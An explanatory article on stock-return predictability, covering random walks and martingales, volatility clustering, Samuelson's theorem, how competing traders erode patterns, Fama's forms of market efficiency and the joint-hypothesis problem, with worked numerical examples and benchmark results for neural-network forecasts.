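# Can stock returns be predicted from public data? The efficient-market argument and its test by machine learning

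## Prices, returns and what counts as a forecast

Returns are predictable if information available today can improve a forecast of what an asset will earn tomorrow, next month or next year. For shares, the question is usually whether public information can do this, meaning prices, company accounts, news and other data that any investor can lawfully obtain, free or for a fee. The main argument against profitable prediction from such data is that traders compete to exploit any pattern in prices that makes money, and their trades move prices until the pattern disappears. Economists connect this argument with market efficiency, the claim that prices reflect a specified set of information, so that trading on that information earns no more than fair compensation for the risk taken.

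The French mathematician Louis Bachelier modelled prices as a random process in 1900. By the early 1970s, according to Pesaran's *Predictability of Asset Returns and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2010), most financial economists held that stock price movements were basically unpredictable. Later studies found some predictability, and machine learning has since let researchers search much larger sets of public data for it. Whether they have succeeded depends a good deal on what counts as a forecast.

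### Returns

The return on a share over a period is the change in its price plus any dividends (cash the company pays to its shareholders), as a percentage of the starting price. A share that starts the year at 100 dollars, pays 2 dollars in dividends and ends the year at 105 dollars has returned 7 percent. If a safe asset such as a short-term government bill paid 4 percent over the same year, the share's excess return was 3 percent.

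Small differences in return compound into large sums. Lo (1997), in *A Nonrandom Walk Down Wall Street*, calculated the value of perfect foresight. One dollar invested in US Treasury bills in January 1926 grew to 14 dollars by December 1996, and one dollar in the stock market grew to 1,370 dollars. An investor who knew each month which of the two would do better, and moved everything there, would have turned one dollar into more than 2.3 billion. Even a slight ability to forecast can therefore pay well, which is why so many people compete to acquire it.

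Van Nieuwerburgh and Koijen (2007), in *Financial Economics, Return Predictability, and Market Efficiency*, give the usual definition of a predictable return. A variable $x$ predicts the return $r$ if the expected return, given today's value of $x$, differs from the plain average:

$$E[r_{t+1} \mid x_t] \neq E[r_{t+1}]$$

Suppose shares return 0.8 percent a month on average, but 1.1 percent after months when dividends were high relative to prices and 0.5 percent after months when they were low. The ratio of dividends to prices then predicts returns, even though shares may still gain or lose 5 percent in any single month. Expecting shares to rise next year because they rise in most years is not a prediction in this sense, because it relies only on the average.

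A stock's return can be unpredictable even when the company is predictable. LeRoy (1990), in *Capital Market Efficiency*, gives the example of a dividend increase that everybody expects. Buyers have already bid up the share price, so shareholders earn only an ordinary return when the larger dividend arrives. They earn more only if the dividend rises by more than investors expected.

### Random walks, martingales and volatility

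Two models of unpredictable prices appear throughout the literature, and writers often confuse them. A martingale is a series whose expected next value, given a stated set of information, is its present value:

$$E[P_{t+1} \mid I_t] = P_t$$

Here $P_t$ is today's price and $I_t$ is the information available today. The idea comes from gambling, where it describes a fair game. Such a price need not be as likely to rise as to fall, although Lo says it is. A share with a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 dollar each day and a 10 percent chance of losing 9 has an expected change of zero. A forecaster who says "up" every day will be right 90 percent of the time and earn nothing on average.

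A random walk, in the strict sense, is a series whose successive changes are independent and identically distributed, like the running total of repeated coin tosses. Lo also describes two weaker versions. In the first, changes are independent but their distribution may vary, so no method, including the chart-reading that traders call technical analysis, can forecast the next change from past prices. In the second, changes are merely uncorrelated, so linear methods such as regression fail, but a nonlinear method might still work. Van Nieuwerburgh and Koijen use the term even more loosely, for any price with unpredictable returns.

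Share prices drift upwards over time, partly because investors require a risk premium, an extra expected return for holding a risky asset. The martingale is therefore a model of prices with this normal return removed. Paul Samuelson derived it in this form from competition in 1965.

A martingale can still be predictable in other respects, such as the size of its moves. For example, a price might move up or down by 1 dollar on calm days and by 3 dollars on turbulent days, with a fair coin toss determining the direction. Each day has a 90 percent chance of being the same kind as the day before. The expected change is always zero, so the price is a martingale. But the average size of the next move is 1.20 dollars after a calm day (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) and 2.80 dollars after a turbulent one. The changes are uncorrelated but not independent, so the price is not a random walk.

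Actual markets behave much like this. Pesaran measured daily returns on S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the index of large US companies, from January 2000 to August 2009. A day's return had a correlation of −0.07 with the previous day's return and −0.09 with the return two days earlier. For the size of the returns, ignoring their sign, the same correlations were 0.26 and 0.36, and they were still statistically detectable after 120 trading days. Since a return is its size multiplied by its sign, Pesaran concludes that returns are hard to predict because their sign is. Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, found the same contrast in share indexes, bonds, currencies and commodities, with some monthly records going back to 1871. Correlations between returns quickly became indistinguishable from zero as the gap between them grew, in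 every group except cryptocurrencies, while volatility, the typical size of price movements, clustered in all of them. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists both facts among the regularities that any model of returns has to match.

Engle (2004), in *Risk and Volatility*, attributes the clustering to news. Wars, elections and central bank meetings bring many announcements close together, and after a single surprise traders may need days to settle on a new price, because each of them watches what the others do. The standard model of the pattern is GARCH, which Tim Bollerslev published in 1986. Its simplest version forecasts tomorrow's variance (the square of the standard deviation) from today's variance and today's surprise $\varepsilon_t$:

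$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha\varepsilon_t^2 + \beta\sigma_t^2$$

With illustrative values of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90 for the three coefficients, and returns in percent, the long-run variance is 1 and a normal day has a standard deviation of 1 percent. A surprise fall of 5 percent on such a day raises the forecast variance to 0.02 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.92, which is a standard deviation of about 1.7 percent. A surprise rise of 5 percent gives the same number, so the model leaves the direction of the next move entirely open. (In real data, falls tend to raise volatility more than rises do, and later versions allow for this.)

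Bollerslev (2022), in *The Story of GARCH*, reports that volatility forecasts of this kind explain as much as half of the variation in daily volatility when researchers measure that volatility accurately from price movements within the day. Return forecasts explain far less. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) used artificial markets in which the true predictor explained between 0 and 1 percent of the variation in returns, a range chosen to be realistic. The claim that returns are unpredictable therefore applies to the average return, not to other features of the series such as volatility.

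### Why price levels look easy to forecast

Many published forecasts concern tomorrow's price and not tomorrow's return, and they often report near-perfect accuracy. The usual measure is R², the share by which a forecast cuts squared error relative to a simple benchmark, here the average price over the whole period. Suppose a price has a standard deviation of 20 over the sample, its daily changes average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast is "tomorrow equals today". The forecast misses by exactly the daily change, so its average squared error is 1. The variance of the price is 20² = 400. Hence

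$$R^2_{\text{levels}} = 1 - \frac{1}{400} = 0.9975$$

The same forecast, restated as a change, is that the price will not change. Its average squared error is still 1, but the variance of the changes is also 1, so R² is 1 − 1/1 = 0. R² was higher in the first calculation only because the benchmark was weak, since nobody would guess tomorrow's price from an average over several years. On a chart the forecast looks excellent because its line is the price line shifted by one day.

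The high R² on price levels also makes real forecasting skill hard to see. A forecast that explained 1 percent of the variance of daily changes might be valuable to a trader, but it would raise the R² on levels only from 0.9975 to 0.997525.

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, tested this on the S&P 500. They trained models on data from January 2006 to about September 2021, then forecast each day's closing level up to July 2025. The inputs were the previous close, five economic and market indicators such as the unemployment rate, and three indicators that traders compute from past prices. The models were linear regressions and two kinds of neural network that read a sequence day by day, the recurrent neural network (RNN) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a variant that retains earlier inputs better. They trained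 24 network designs 30 times each and compared average errors with those of a forecast that tomorrow's close will equal today's.

| Forecast | Typical error (index points) | Correlation with actual level |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow equals today | 53.16 | 0.9973 |
| Best RNN | 53.97 | 0.9972 |
| Best LSTM | 54.06 | 0.9972 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | 0.9971 |

No model had a lower average error than the rule that uses only today's price. The correlations are all so high that they barely distinguish the methods.

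Sitaula and Opitz attribute the better results in earlier work to three practices. Some researchers smooth the price series before testing, so the model is tested on a calmer series than the one investors faced. They estimate that this alone can take 10 to 20 points off the error. (Smoothing only the training data is legitimate.) Others report the best of many training runs, which lowers the reported error by 1 to 3 points. In the benchmark, one of the 180 runs of the simplest RNNs beat the naive rule with an error of 52.99, although every design lost to it on average. Others leave the naive rule out of the comparison, which does not change the error but prevents readers from seeing that the model has learned nothing useful. Together, Sitaula and Opitz say, these practices can turn a properly measured error of about 55 points into a reported 34. They don't tabulate the runs behind that combined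 figure, so it is best treated as an estimate.

The benchmark is strong evidence against claims of large improvements in forecasting the index a day ahead, but much weaker evidence against claims of small ones. Explaining 1 percent of the variance of daily changes would lower an error of 53.16 points by only about 0.27 points, and even the steadiest network's results varied by more than that between training runs. Sitaula and Opitz note that 966 test days are too few to detect a slight difference, and they suggest returns as a better target.

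### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a fund forecasts returns and moves its money between shares each month according to a rule. It first runs a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed on past data, say 240 monthly decisions over twenty years. Each simulated decision may use only what investors could have known then. If the rule trades on 31 December using accounts that a company published the following March, the backtest has look-ahead bias.

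To judge the forecasts, the fund computes an out-of-sample R², using data that played no part in building them:

$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat{r}_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar{r}_t)^2}$$

Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the forecast and $\bar{r}_t$ is the average of the returns up to that point. If the squared errors add up to 398 for the forecast and 400 for the past average, the out-of-sample R² is 0.5 percent. If the forecast's squared errors add up to 404 instead, the R² is −1 percent, and the fund would have forecast more accurately with the past average than with its model.

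Suppose the strategy's excess return, meaning its return above the risk-free rate, averages 8 percent a year with a standard deviation of 20 percent. Its Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by that standard deviation, is 0.4. Trading costs reduce the excess return. They consist of fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the price movement that a trade itself causes. Traders measure them in basis points, each one hundredth of one percent. If each monthly reshuffle costs 10 basis points of the fund's value, the total is 120 basis points, or 1.2 percent, a year, which leaves an average excess return of 6.8 percent.

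Suppose a fund earns 8 percent above the risk-free rate before costs and 6.8 percent after costs, while the market earns 5 percent above the risk-free rate. Suppose also that the fund's holdings tend to move 1.3 times as much as the market. An investor could have earned 1.3 × 5 = 6.5 percent above the risk-free rate by borrowing to hold more of the market. Alpha is the part of a return left after subtracting what the portfolio's known risk exposures explain, so the fund's alpha is 1.5 percent before costs and 0.3 percent after costs.

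The example raises three separate questions: whether returns are statistically predictable, whether the prediction is profitable after costs, and whether the profit exceeds the reward for risk. An out-of-sample R² reliably above zero would settle the first. For this imaginary fund, the answer is yes to the first two and barely yes to the third. People who claim that somebody has "predicted the market" often show evidence on one of these questions and assume the answers to the others.

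A well-known study by Lo and Craig MacKinlay tested whether stock prices follow a random walk, in which the variance of two-week returns is exactly twice that of one-week returns. Using US data from 1962 to 1992, Lo reports that for an index giving every company equal weight, the two-week variance was 27 percent higher than it would be in a random walk, which implies a correlation of about 0.27 between one week's return and the next. The test statistic, which allows for changing volatility, was 5.29, above the usual threshold of 1.96, so volatility clustering alone cannot account for the result. For an index that weights companies by market value, the excess was only 6 percent and the statistic was 1.54, below the threshold. The predictability therefore appeared mainly in the index that gave small companies more weight. Investors may not have been able to profit from it, because Lo cautions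 that the costs of trading on the pattern might outweigh the gains, and Pesaran observes that predictability and trading costs seem to rise together. Even a profit after costs could have been ordinary compensation for holding riskier shares.

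## Why competition removes predictable price changes

Evidence that prices are hard to forecast built up for decades before economists could explain it well. Louis Bachelier's 1900 thesis, *The Theory of Speculation*, rests on the principle that a speculator's expected gain is zero. Bachelier studied the prices of a French government bond, the 3 percent *rente*, and of contracts on it from 1894 to 1898. The bond paid steady interest, so a buyer could expect a small gain. Bachelier calculated that someone who bought it for cash would be ahead after a year nine times out of ten, so he corrected the prices for this income. He argued that traders as a whole can expect neither a rise nor a fall in the corrected prices, because there are as many buyers as sellers.

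This argument is weak because purchases equal sales at every price, including one that is plainly too low. *Louis Bachelier on the Centenary of Théorie de la Spéculation* (Courtault, Kabanov and colleagues, 2000) describes the zero expected gain as an axiom that Bachelier accepted. His data mostly tested the size of price movements. He calculated from option prices that the bond should finish half of all months within 46 centimes of its corrected starting price, and it did so in 33 months out of 60. For single days the limit was 9 centimes, and the price stayed within it on 815 days out of 1,452. The fit is reasonable, but a price can make moves of the right size and still drift in a predictable direction.

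Bachelier's supervisor, the mathematician Henri Poincaré, gave a better reason in his thesis report, which Courtault and colleagues reprint. If expected gains were not zero, Poincaré wrote, there would always be people whose actions restored the balance. He added that they would notice only large deviations, so one should not expect the principle to hold exactly.

Alfred Cowles, an American economist, tested forecasters instead of prices. Cowles (1933), in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, examined the records of professional agencies, including fire insurance companies that invested in shares and financial services that recommended them. According to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*, sixteen services made about 7,500 recommendations of individual stocks between January 1928 and July 1932, and on average these did 1.43 percent a year worse than the average stock.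 Even the best individual records were probably luck. If each of the sixteen services had a 50 percent chance of beating the market in any year, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would beat it four years running. Cowles also checked 24 financial publications that forecast the market as a whole and found no evidence of skill among them, according to his later follow-up (excerpted in the reading list *Bibliographie financière*).

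Cowles's forecasters may have just been bad at their job. The British statistician Maurice Kendall avoided this problem in *The Analysis of Economic Time-Series* (1953) by studying prices directly. He looked for correlations between successive changes in 19 indexes of British industrial shares and in cotton and wheat prices. He found so little correlation that past changes were almost no help in forecasting the next one. This was puzzling because prices depend on things like harvests and company profits, which have seasons and trends that people can partly foresee.

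### Samuelson's theorem

Paul Samuelson resolved the puzzle in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. His subject was the futures price of a commodity, the price that traders agree today for delivery on a fixed later date. Let $P_T$ be the price at which wheat will sell on the delivery date $T$, and $F_t$ the futures price today. On the delivery date itself the two must be equal, since otherwise anyone could buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. Before that date nobody knows $P_T$. Samuelson assumed that traders set the futures price at its expected value, given the information they have:

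$$F_t = E[P_T \mid I_t]$$

Tomorrow they will know more, and the same rule will give $F_{t+1} = E[P_T \mid I_{t+1}]$. To forecast tomorrow's futures price is therefore to forecast a forecast. The law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability, states that today's expectation of a later and better-informed expectation is just today's expectation. Hence

$$E[F_{t+1} \mid I_t] = E\big[E[P_T \mid I_{t+1}] \mid I_t\big] = E[P_T \mid I_t] = F_t$$

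The expected change in the futures price is zero, so the price is a martingale. The law of iterated expectations requires only that tomorrow's information include everything traders know today.

For example, suppose wheat will be worth 4 dollars a bushel after a good harvest and 6 dollars after a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The futures price is 5 dollars. Next month a crop report will put the chance of a good harvest at either 80 or 20 percent, again with equal likelihood. The futures price will then move to 4.40 dollars (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6) or 5.60 dollars, which average to today's price of 5 dollars. If traders could tell in advance that the report would probably point to a good harvest, they would already have marked the price down.

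The price of wheat itself may still follow a predictable course. If everybody knows that wheat becomes scarce each spring and rises from 5 dollars to 6, a contract for spring delivery already costs 6 dollars in the autumn, and its holder gains nothing from the rise. According to Delcey, in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Samuelson showed in 1973 that the result carries over to shares, if a share's price equals the expected value of its future dividends, discounted for the time until they arrive. The original paper also allows for a normal return. If traders require a gain of $\lambda$ per period, then

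$$E[F_{t+1} \mid I_t] = (1+\lambda)F_t$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5 percent a month, an asset that costs 100 dollars today has an expected value of 100.50 dollars in a month, regardless of today's news.

Samuelson used competition to justify his assumption about traders, not as a step in the proof. He wrote that it was "tempting to assume" that people in the market make as full use as they can of the probabilities. The theorem assumes that traders know the right probabilities, act on them, and require either no reward for risk or a constant one. Suppose the true chance of a good harvest is 70 percent, but traders believe it is 50 percent and so set the futures price at 5 dollars, when the expected value of the wheat is 4.60 dollars. Anyone who knows the true chance can then forecast a fall of 40 cents. The theorem does not establish whether such a person exists.

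Samuelson wrote of his result, in a passage that Delcey quotes, "It does not prove that actual competitive markets work well." He added that it does not prove that speculation is a good thing, or that a successful speculator has done anything good for anybody else. He also warned that random changes are not evidence of competition. If a monopolist sells at a fixed price to customers whose demand depends on many small, independent influences, the quantity sold may behave like a random walk.

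### How traders remove a pattern

The case for Samuelson's assumption has to come from what traders do when prices are wrong. Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, described this in the same year. In *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, Fama (1965) considered it too strong to assume that news arrives at random, though that would be the simplest explanation of random price changes. Good news may tend to follow good news. Investors also copy one another, so a few enthusiastic buyers attract more and the price rises well above what the company's prospects justify. Either would produce trends in prices.

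Fama argues that traders who recognise a trend will trade against it. Those who are good at valuing companies sell when a price rises too far above the company's value, because they expect it to fall back. Traders who study only past prices can do the same without knowing what the company is worth, if they have learned what the beginning of a run in prices looks like. As long as these traders have "sufficient resources", their sales stop the run early.

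The same reasoning applies to slow reactions. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from 100 dollars to 110, but after such news the price usually rises to 106 on the first day and takes a week to rise the rest of the way. Anyone who has studied earlier announcements will buy at 106. If enough people do so, the price reaches about 110 on the first day. Because nobody knows the value exactly, Fama expected the first move to be too large as often as too small. Traders can't exploit these errors because they can't tell in advance whether a particular move will be too large or too small.

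When chart readers successfully trade on patterns in past prices, they remove those patterns, and studying past prices is no longer profitable. Fama thought that analysts of companies who are consistently better than others at predicting new information or judging its effects would still usually earn more, because new information keeps arriving.

### How much of a pattern survives

Fama made the argument in words. A simple model shows how much of a pattern traders would leave behind. Suppose a share is going to rise by $m$ percent tomorrow and $n$ traders know this. They buy today, and each million dollars of purchases raises today's price by $k$ percent. If trader $i$ buys $q_i$ million dollars' worth and all of them together buy $Q$, the rise that remains for tomorrow is $m - kQ$, and the trader's profit is

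$$\pi_i = q_i\,(m - kQ)$$

A larger purchase earns the remaining rise on more shares, but it also makes that rise smaller. Profit is greatest where the two effects balance, at $m - kQ - kq_i = 0$. The traders are identical, so $Q = nq$, which gives $q = m/(k(n+1))$. The price change that remains is then

$$m - kQ = m - \frac{n}{n+1}\,m = \frac{m}{n+1}$$

Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices change the result. If they cost each trader $c$ percent of the amount traded, and $c$ is less than $m$, the profit becomes $q_i(m - kQ - c)$ and the same steps leave

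$$\frac{m + nc}{n+1}$$

The table assumes a known rise of 1 percent and a price impact of 0.1 percent per million dollars. In the cases that include a cost, it is 0.2 percent.

| Traders who know | Rise left, no cost | Profit per trader, no cost | Rise left, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | $25,000 | 0.60% |
| 9 | 0.10% | $1,000 | 0.28% |
| 99 | 0.01% | $10 | 0.208% |

A single trader stops halfway, because buying more would raise the price of the whole purchase. Nine traders go further, because each bears only part of the loss that an extra purchase causes the group. With equally accurate information in all three cases, the single trader makes 25,000 dollars, nine traders make 9,000 between them, and ninety-nine make 990 between them.

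The last column approaches 0.2 percent as more traders join but never reaches zero. Competition removes only the part of a pattern that exceeds the cost of trading on it. If the cost is higher than the whole rise, nobody trades and the pattern stays as it was. Fama gives the example of a price that rises by a tiny amount one day and falls by the same amount the next, forever. A statistician would find perfect dependence in such a series, but trading on it would not be profitable after costs. Fama argues that the random walk is a good enough description for a trader as long as past prices cannot help anyone do better than buying and holding the share.

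The traders in the model make the rise happen earlier. With nine of them and no costs, a share that would have gone from 100 dollars today to 101 tomorrow goes to 100.90 today. If the share rose every Friday, traders would buy on Thursday. The Thursday rise would soon become a pattern too, and others would buy on Wednesday. This can continue until the price moves as soon as traders learn the reason for the move. Since nobody can know beforehand what they will learn, the change looks random.

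### What the argument takes for granted

The model relies on several assumptions that real markets do not always meet. The next table starts with nine traders and no trading costs, then drops one assumption at a time.

| Premise | What happens instead | Price change left |
|---|---|---|
| All hold | | 0.10% |
| Traders notice the pattern | Nobody notices it | 1.00% |
| The pattern is real | Traders expect a 1% rise, but none is coming | −0.90% |
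| Traders have capital | Each can buy only $500,000 worth | 0.55% |
| Trading is cheap | Trading costs 0.2% | 0.28% |
| Traders compete | The nine act as one | 0.50% |
| The risk is bearable | Each requires more return as the position grows | 0.53% |

Competition removes predictable price changes only if traders notice them. If nobody notices a pattern, it remains at full size, and the first person to find it can make money. A forecaster with a new method hopes to find a pattern that others have missed. Traders are unlikely to notice every pattern, because searching takes time and money, and people will not search unless they expect something in return.

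Traders who act on a false pattern can create a real one in the opposite direction, from which somebody else could profit. If nine traders wrongly expect a rise of 1 percent and each buys 1 million dollars' worth of the stock, together they push the price up by 0.9 percent. The price then falls back, and each loses about 9,000 dollars.

A shortage of capital matters most when the mispricing is large or lasts a long time, because a trader may run out of money before the price corrects. In the table, nine traders with half a million dollars each can buy only $4.5 million worth, half of what they would like. Fama's argument therefore depends heavily on traders having "sufficient resources".

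Competition can fail even if every trader is rich and well informed. If the nine traders agreed to share the profit, together they would buy as much as the single trader in the first table and leave half the rise in place. The agreement would be hard to keep because any one of them could gain by secretly buying more. Competition might also fail because only one firm knows the pattern, and that firm has good reason to trade slowly and keep quiet.

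The model treats the rise as certain, but actual forecasts are mostly wrong about any single day. In the last row, each trader requires an extra 0.9 percentage points of expected return for every million dollars already held, and the traders buy about half as much as before. More traders would reduce the predictable rise that remains, but only if they can spread the risk among themselves. In a recession most shares fall together and most investors lose at once, so adding traders helps little. An expected return that compensates for this kind of risk can persist even when it is public knowledge, because investors who know about it may still not want to hold more shares.

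These premises hold to varying degrees, and the argument doesn't establish how quickly a pattern should fade. A widely known pattern in the shares of large companies, which are cheap to trade, should not last long. For small companies, where trading costs more and a modest purchase moves the price, much larger patterns are compatible with the argument. Lo's weekly results fit this, but they don't prove that trading costs were the reason.

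### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Acting on a stock forecast can change the return it predicts. By contrast, a meteorologist can publish a successful method, and it will work as well the following year, because people who take umbrellas do not change the chance of rain. In the model, a forecast that the share will rise by 1 percent tomorrow is correct if nobody acts on it. If ninety-nine traders act on it, their buying raises the price today and leaves a rise of only 0.01 percent for tomorrow. They correctly predicted what the share would be worth, but overestimated its return.

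Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, conclude that stable patterns are unlikely to last and "will self-destruct" once a large number of investors discover them. Past returns are therefore a poor guide to what a pattern will earn. Suppose a pattern earned 1 percent a month for fifteen years, until many traders found it, and 0.1 percent a month for the next five. The average over the twenty years is 0.775 percent, nearly eight times what the pattern now earns. A longer record improves the estimate in most sciences, but most of this record dates from before many traders knew the pattern. Timmermann and Granger note that such changes complicate both the search for good forecasts and formal tests of market efficiency.

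Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, expressed the same idea in a 2009 essay by calling markets anti-inductive. Induction means expecting a regularity to continue because it has held so far. Each new observation of a regularity in physics is a reason to expect it again, but a market regularity that everyone can see also gives people a reason to trade in a way that ends it. The term is too strong if taken to mean that old patterns reverse. In the model, the remaining price change shrinks towards zero or the cost of trading, and it reverses only when traders have overestimated the pattern.

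The argument also applies only to patterns that tell traders whether to buy or sell. Volatility clustering doesn't, so it has survived even though traders have known about it for decades. Those who expect a turbulent day can buy options, which are worth more when prices move a lot. Competition then raises the price of the options until they are no longer a bargain, but the share remains as turbulent as before.

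## What market efficiency claims and how it can be tested

Competition can remove a pattern only if traders have the information that reveals it. A market may therefore be efficient with respect to some information and inefficient with respect to the rest. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and conceded that this definition is too general to test. A testable version compares a share's return with $r^*_t$, the return that investors require for its risk, given a stated set of information $I_t$:

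$$E[r_{t+1} - r^*_t \mid I_t] = 0$$

Fama distinguished three forms of efficiency by what the information set $I_t$ contains. In the weak form it contains only past prices and returns. In the semi-strong form it contains all public information, and in the strong form it also contains private information, such as a director's knowledge of a coming merger. As LeRoy points out, the strong form implies the semi-strong and the semi-strong implies the weak, but not the other way round.

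The question of whether public data can forecast stock returns concerns the semi-strong form. A model that profits from past prices alone would also refute the weak form. An insider's profits would refute only the strong form, against which there is already good evidence. According to *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Franzoni, 2026), prices begin to rise several days before a company announces good news but reach their new level only at the announcement, so some people knew early and the price did not yet reflect all they knew.

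### Trading costs and methods not yet invented

Prices could reflect all information exactly only if gathering it and trading on it cost nothing. Fama therefore calls this strict version of market efficiency "surely false" in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991), a sequel to his survey, and keeps it only as a benchmark. He considers Michael Jensen's 1978 version more sensible, in which prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on it no longer exceeds the cost. Under that version, a predictable rise of 0.15 percent does not violate efficiency if trading costs 0.2 percent, but it does if a firm can trade for 0.05 percent. A test therefore has to specify whose costs it uses.

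Traders also need a method for turning information into forecasts. Timmermann and Granger added this to the definition, and Kahra, Schadewitz and Blevins (2005), in *Chasing Trends down Wall Street*, set out their version in detail. Let $M_t$ be the set of forecasting models available at time $t$, including their formulas, predictors and methods of estimation. In simplified notation, the market is efficient if

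$$E[\pi_{t+1}(g) \mid I_t] \le 0 \quad \text{for every model } g \text{ in } M_t$$

where $\pi_{t+1}(g)$ is the profit from trading on the forecasts of model $g$, after costs and an allowance for risk.

Suppose a researcher in 2020 trains a large neural network on accounts that companies published before 1980, then simulates trading in 1980. The strategy earns 6 percent after trading costs and an adjustment for risk. All of its inputs were public at the time, so the data contain no look-ahead. But no computer in 1980 could have trained the network, so it was not in $M_{1980}$, and the result is consistent with efficiency in 1980. If an ordinary regression, which economists already used in 1980, had earned the same 6 percent, the result would be evidence against efficiency.

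Even a simple rule can be unavailable in practice. Suppose the researcher tries 10,000 rules on the data for the 1980s and reports the best one, which is to buy shares with a certain ratio of inventories to sales. A trader in 1980 could have calculated the ratio by hand but had no reason to prefer it to the other 9,999 rules. Timmermann and Granger therefore want a test to specify the search method as well as the models. It should also specify the information available at the time, a model of the risk premium, and the costs and restrictions that traders faced. (Ian Martin and Stefan Nagel have shown that patterns can appear in past data even if investors made the best possible use of what they knew.)

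This definition allows someone with a new method to beat an efficient market for a while. Kahra and colleagues call this the method's "honeymoon" period, which ends when enough others adopt it. They tested a trend-following rule on the S&P 500 from 1940 to 2005 and found that it beat buying and holding for about twenty years from the early 1960s, but not afterwards. They could not tell whether traders had learned the pattern or the market had changed for other reasons.

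### The joint-hypothesis problem

All of these definitions depend on the return that investors require for risk, which nobody can observe. Suppose a portfolio has earned 12 percent a year. A model based only on how the portfolio moves with the market gives a required return of 8 percent, which leaves an alpha of 4 percent. A second model adds a reward for holding shares that do badly in recessions and gives a required return of 12 percent, so alpha is zero. The 4 percent alpha in the first model could therefore mean either that the market mispriced these shares or that the model left out a risk.

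Every test of market efficiency also tests a model of the required return, which economists call the joint-hypothesis problem. Fama concludes that "market efficiency per se is not testable". Franzoni observes that a researcher who believes in efficiency can attribute any anomaly to a risk the model omits, while one who doubts it can attribute the same anomaly to investor error.

The problem is much less serious over short periods. Franzoni puts the average daily return on the market at about 0.04 percent, which adds up to about 10 percent over a year of 252 trading days. If a model of risk misstates the expected return by half, the error is 5 percentage points over a year but only 0.02 percentage points over a day. If a share reliably drifted up by 3 percent in the week after good news, no plausible reward for risk could account for it.

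For this reason Fama regards event studies, which measure returns around announcements, as the most direct evidence on efficiency, and he found that they mostly support it. The best-known exception is that prices keep drifting in the direction of an earnings surprise after the announcement, though Franzoni reports that this drift has shrunk in recent years.

### Predictable returns without a free profit

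Samuelson's theorem takes the required return as given. In 1973 LeRoy concluded that prices would generally not follow a martingale if the required return depended on the riskiness of shares and on how much investors dislike risk. Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, reached the same conclusion in a model of identical, well-informed consumers who own shares in businesses whose output varies unpredictably.

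Suppose one of these consumers considers buying a little more of a share. Its price is $p_t$, and each dollar spent on it costs the consumer $u'(c_t)$, the satisfaction that an extra dollar of consumption would bring today. Next year the share will be worth $x_{t+1}$, including dividends. Each of those dollars will bring satisfaction $u'(c_{t+1})$, which the consumer multiplies by a number $\beta$, slightly below 1, for having to wait. If the consumer is content with the shares already held, the cost and the expected benefit of buying more must be equal:

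$$p_t\,u'(c_t) = E[\beta\,u'(c_{t+1})\,x_{t+1} \mid I_t]$$

Dividing by $u'(c_t)$ gives the central equation of asset pricing:

$$p_t = E[m_{t+1}x_{t+1} \mid I_t], \qquad m_{t+1} = \beta\,\frac{u'(c_{t+1})}{u'(c_t)}$$

The stochastic discount factor $m$ measures how much a dollar in each possible future is worth to the consumer today. It is high for futures in which the consumer will be poor and an extra dollar will matter more. Let $R = x/p$ be one plus the return. Dividing the equation by the price gives $1 = E[mR]$, and since the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values plus the covariance,

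$$E[R_{t+1} \mid I_t] = \frac{1 - \operatorname{cov}(m_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid I_t)}{E[m_{t+1} \mid I_t]}$$

If consumers are indifferent to risk, $m$ always equals $\beta$, the covariance is zero and the expected return is constant, as in Samuelson's theorem. Otherwise, the expected return depends on the covariance and on the average of $m$. Both can change with the publicly known state of the economy, and the expected return is then predictable even though no investor has made a mistake. Lucas concluded that testing whether prices follow a martingale is not enough to determine whether a market is efficient.

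Suppose a share will pay 124 dollars next year if the economy does well and 84 dollars if it does badly. The two are equally likely, so the expected payout is 104 dollars. A safe bond earns nothing. When the economy does badly, many people have lost income or fear for their jobs, so they value money more than they would if it did well.

| Today's economy | Value of a dollar if next year is good | Value of a dollar if next year is bad | Share price | Expected return |
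|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $0.80 | $1.20 | $100.00 | 4% |
| Recession | $0.615 | $1.385 | $96.30 | 8% |

The price in normal times is 0.5 × 0.80 × 124 + 0.5 × 1.20 × 84 = 100 dollars, and the same calculation gives 96.30 dollars in a recession. The lower price in a recession forecasts a higher return of 8 percent. A forecaster who noticed this could achieve a positive out-of-sample R² but would have no alpha, because the required return in a recession is also 8 percent.

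Someone who borrowed 96.30 dollars in the recession to buy the share would either gain 27.70 dollars or lose 12.30, an average gain of 7.70 dollars. But the loss would come when a dollar is worth 1.385 and the gain when it is worth 0.615. Weighted by these values, the gain and the loss are equal (27.70 × 0.615 = 12.30 × 1.385), so the typical investor has no reason to buy more. Someone with an unusually secure job might buy more, and would earn more on average for taking a risk that others don't want.

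In a real recession, expected payouts fall too. If the expected payout fell to 90 dollars and the required return were still 8 percent, the price would be 83.33 dollars. The fall in payouts would lower the price further without changing the expected return.

Fama finds that expected returns on both shares and bonds tend to be high when business is poor, so he leans towards the rational explanation. He admits that this would not persuade someone who believes in bubbles, because waves of optimism and pessimism could also follow the business cycle and affect both markets at once.

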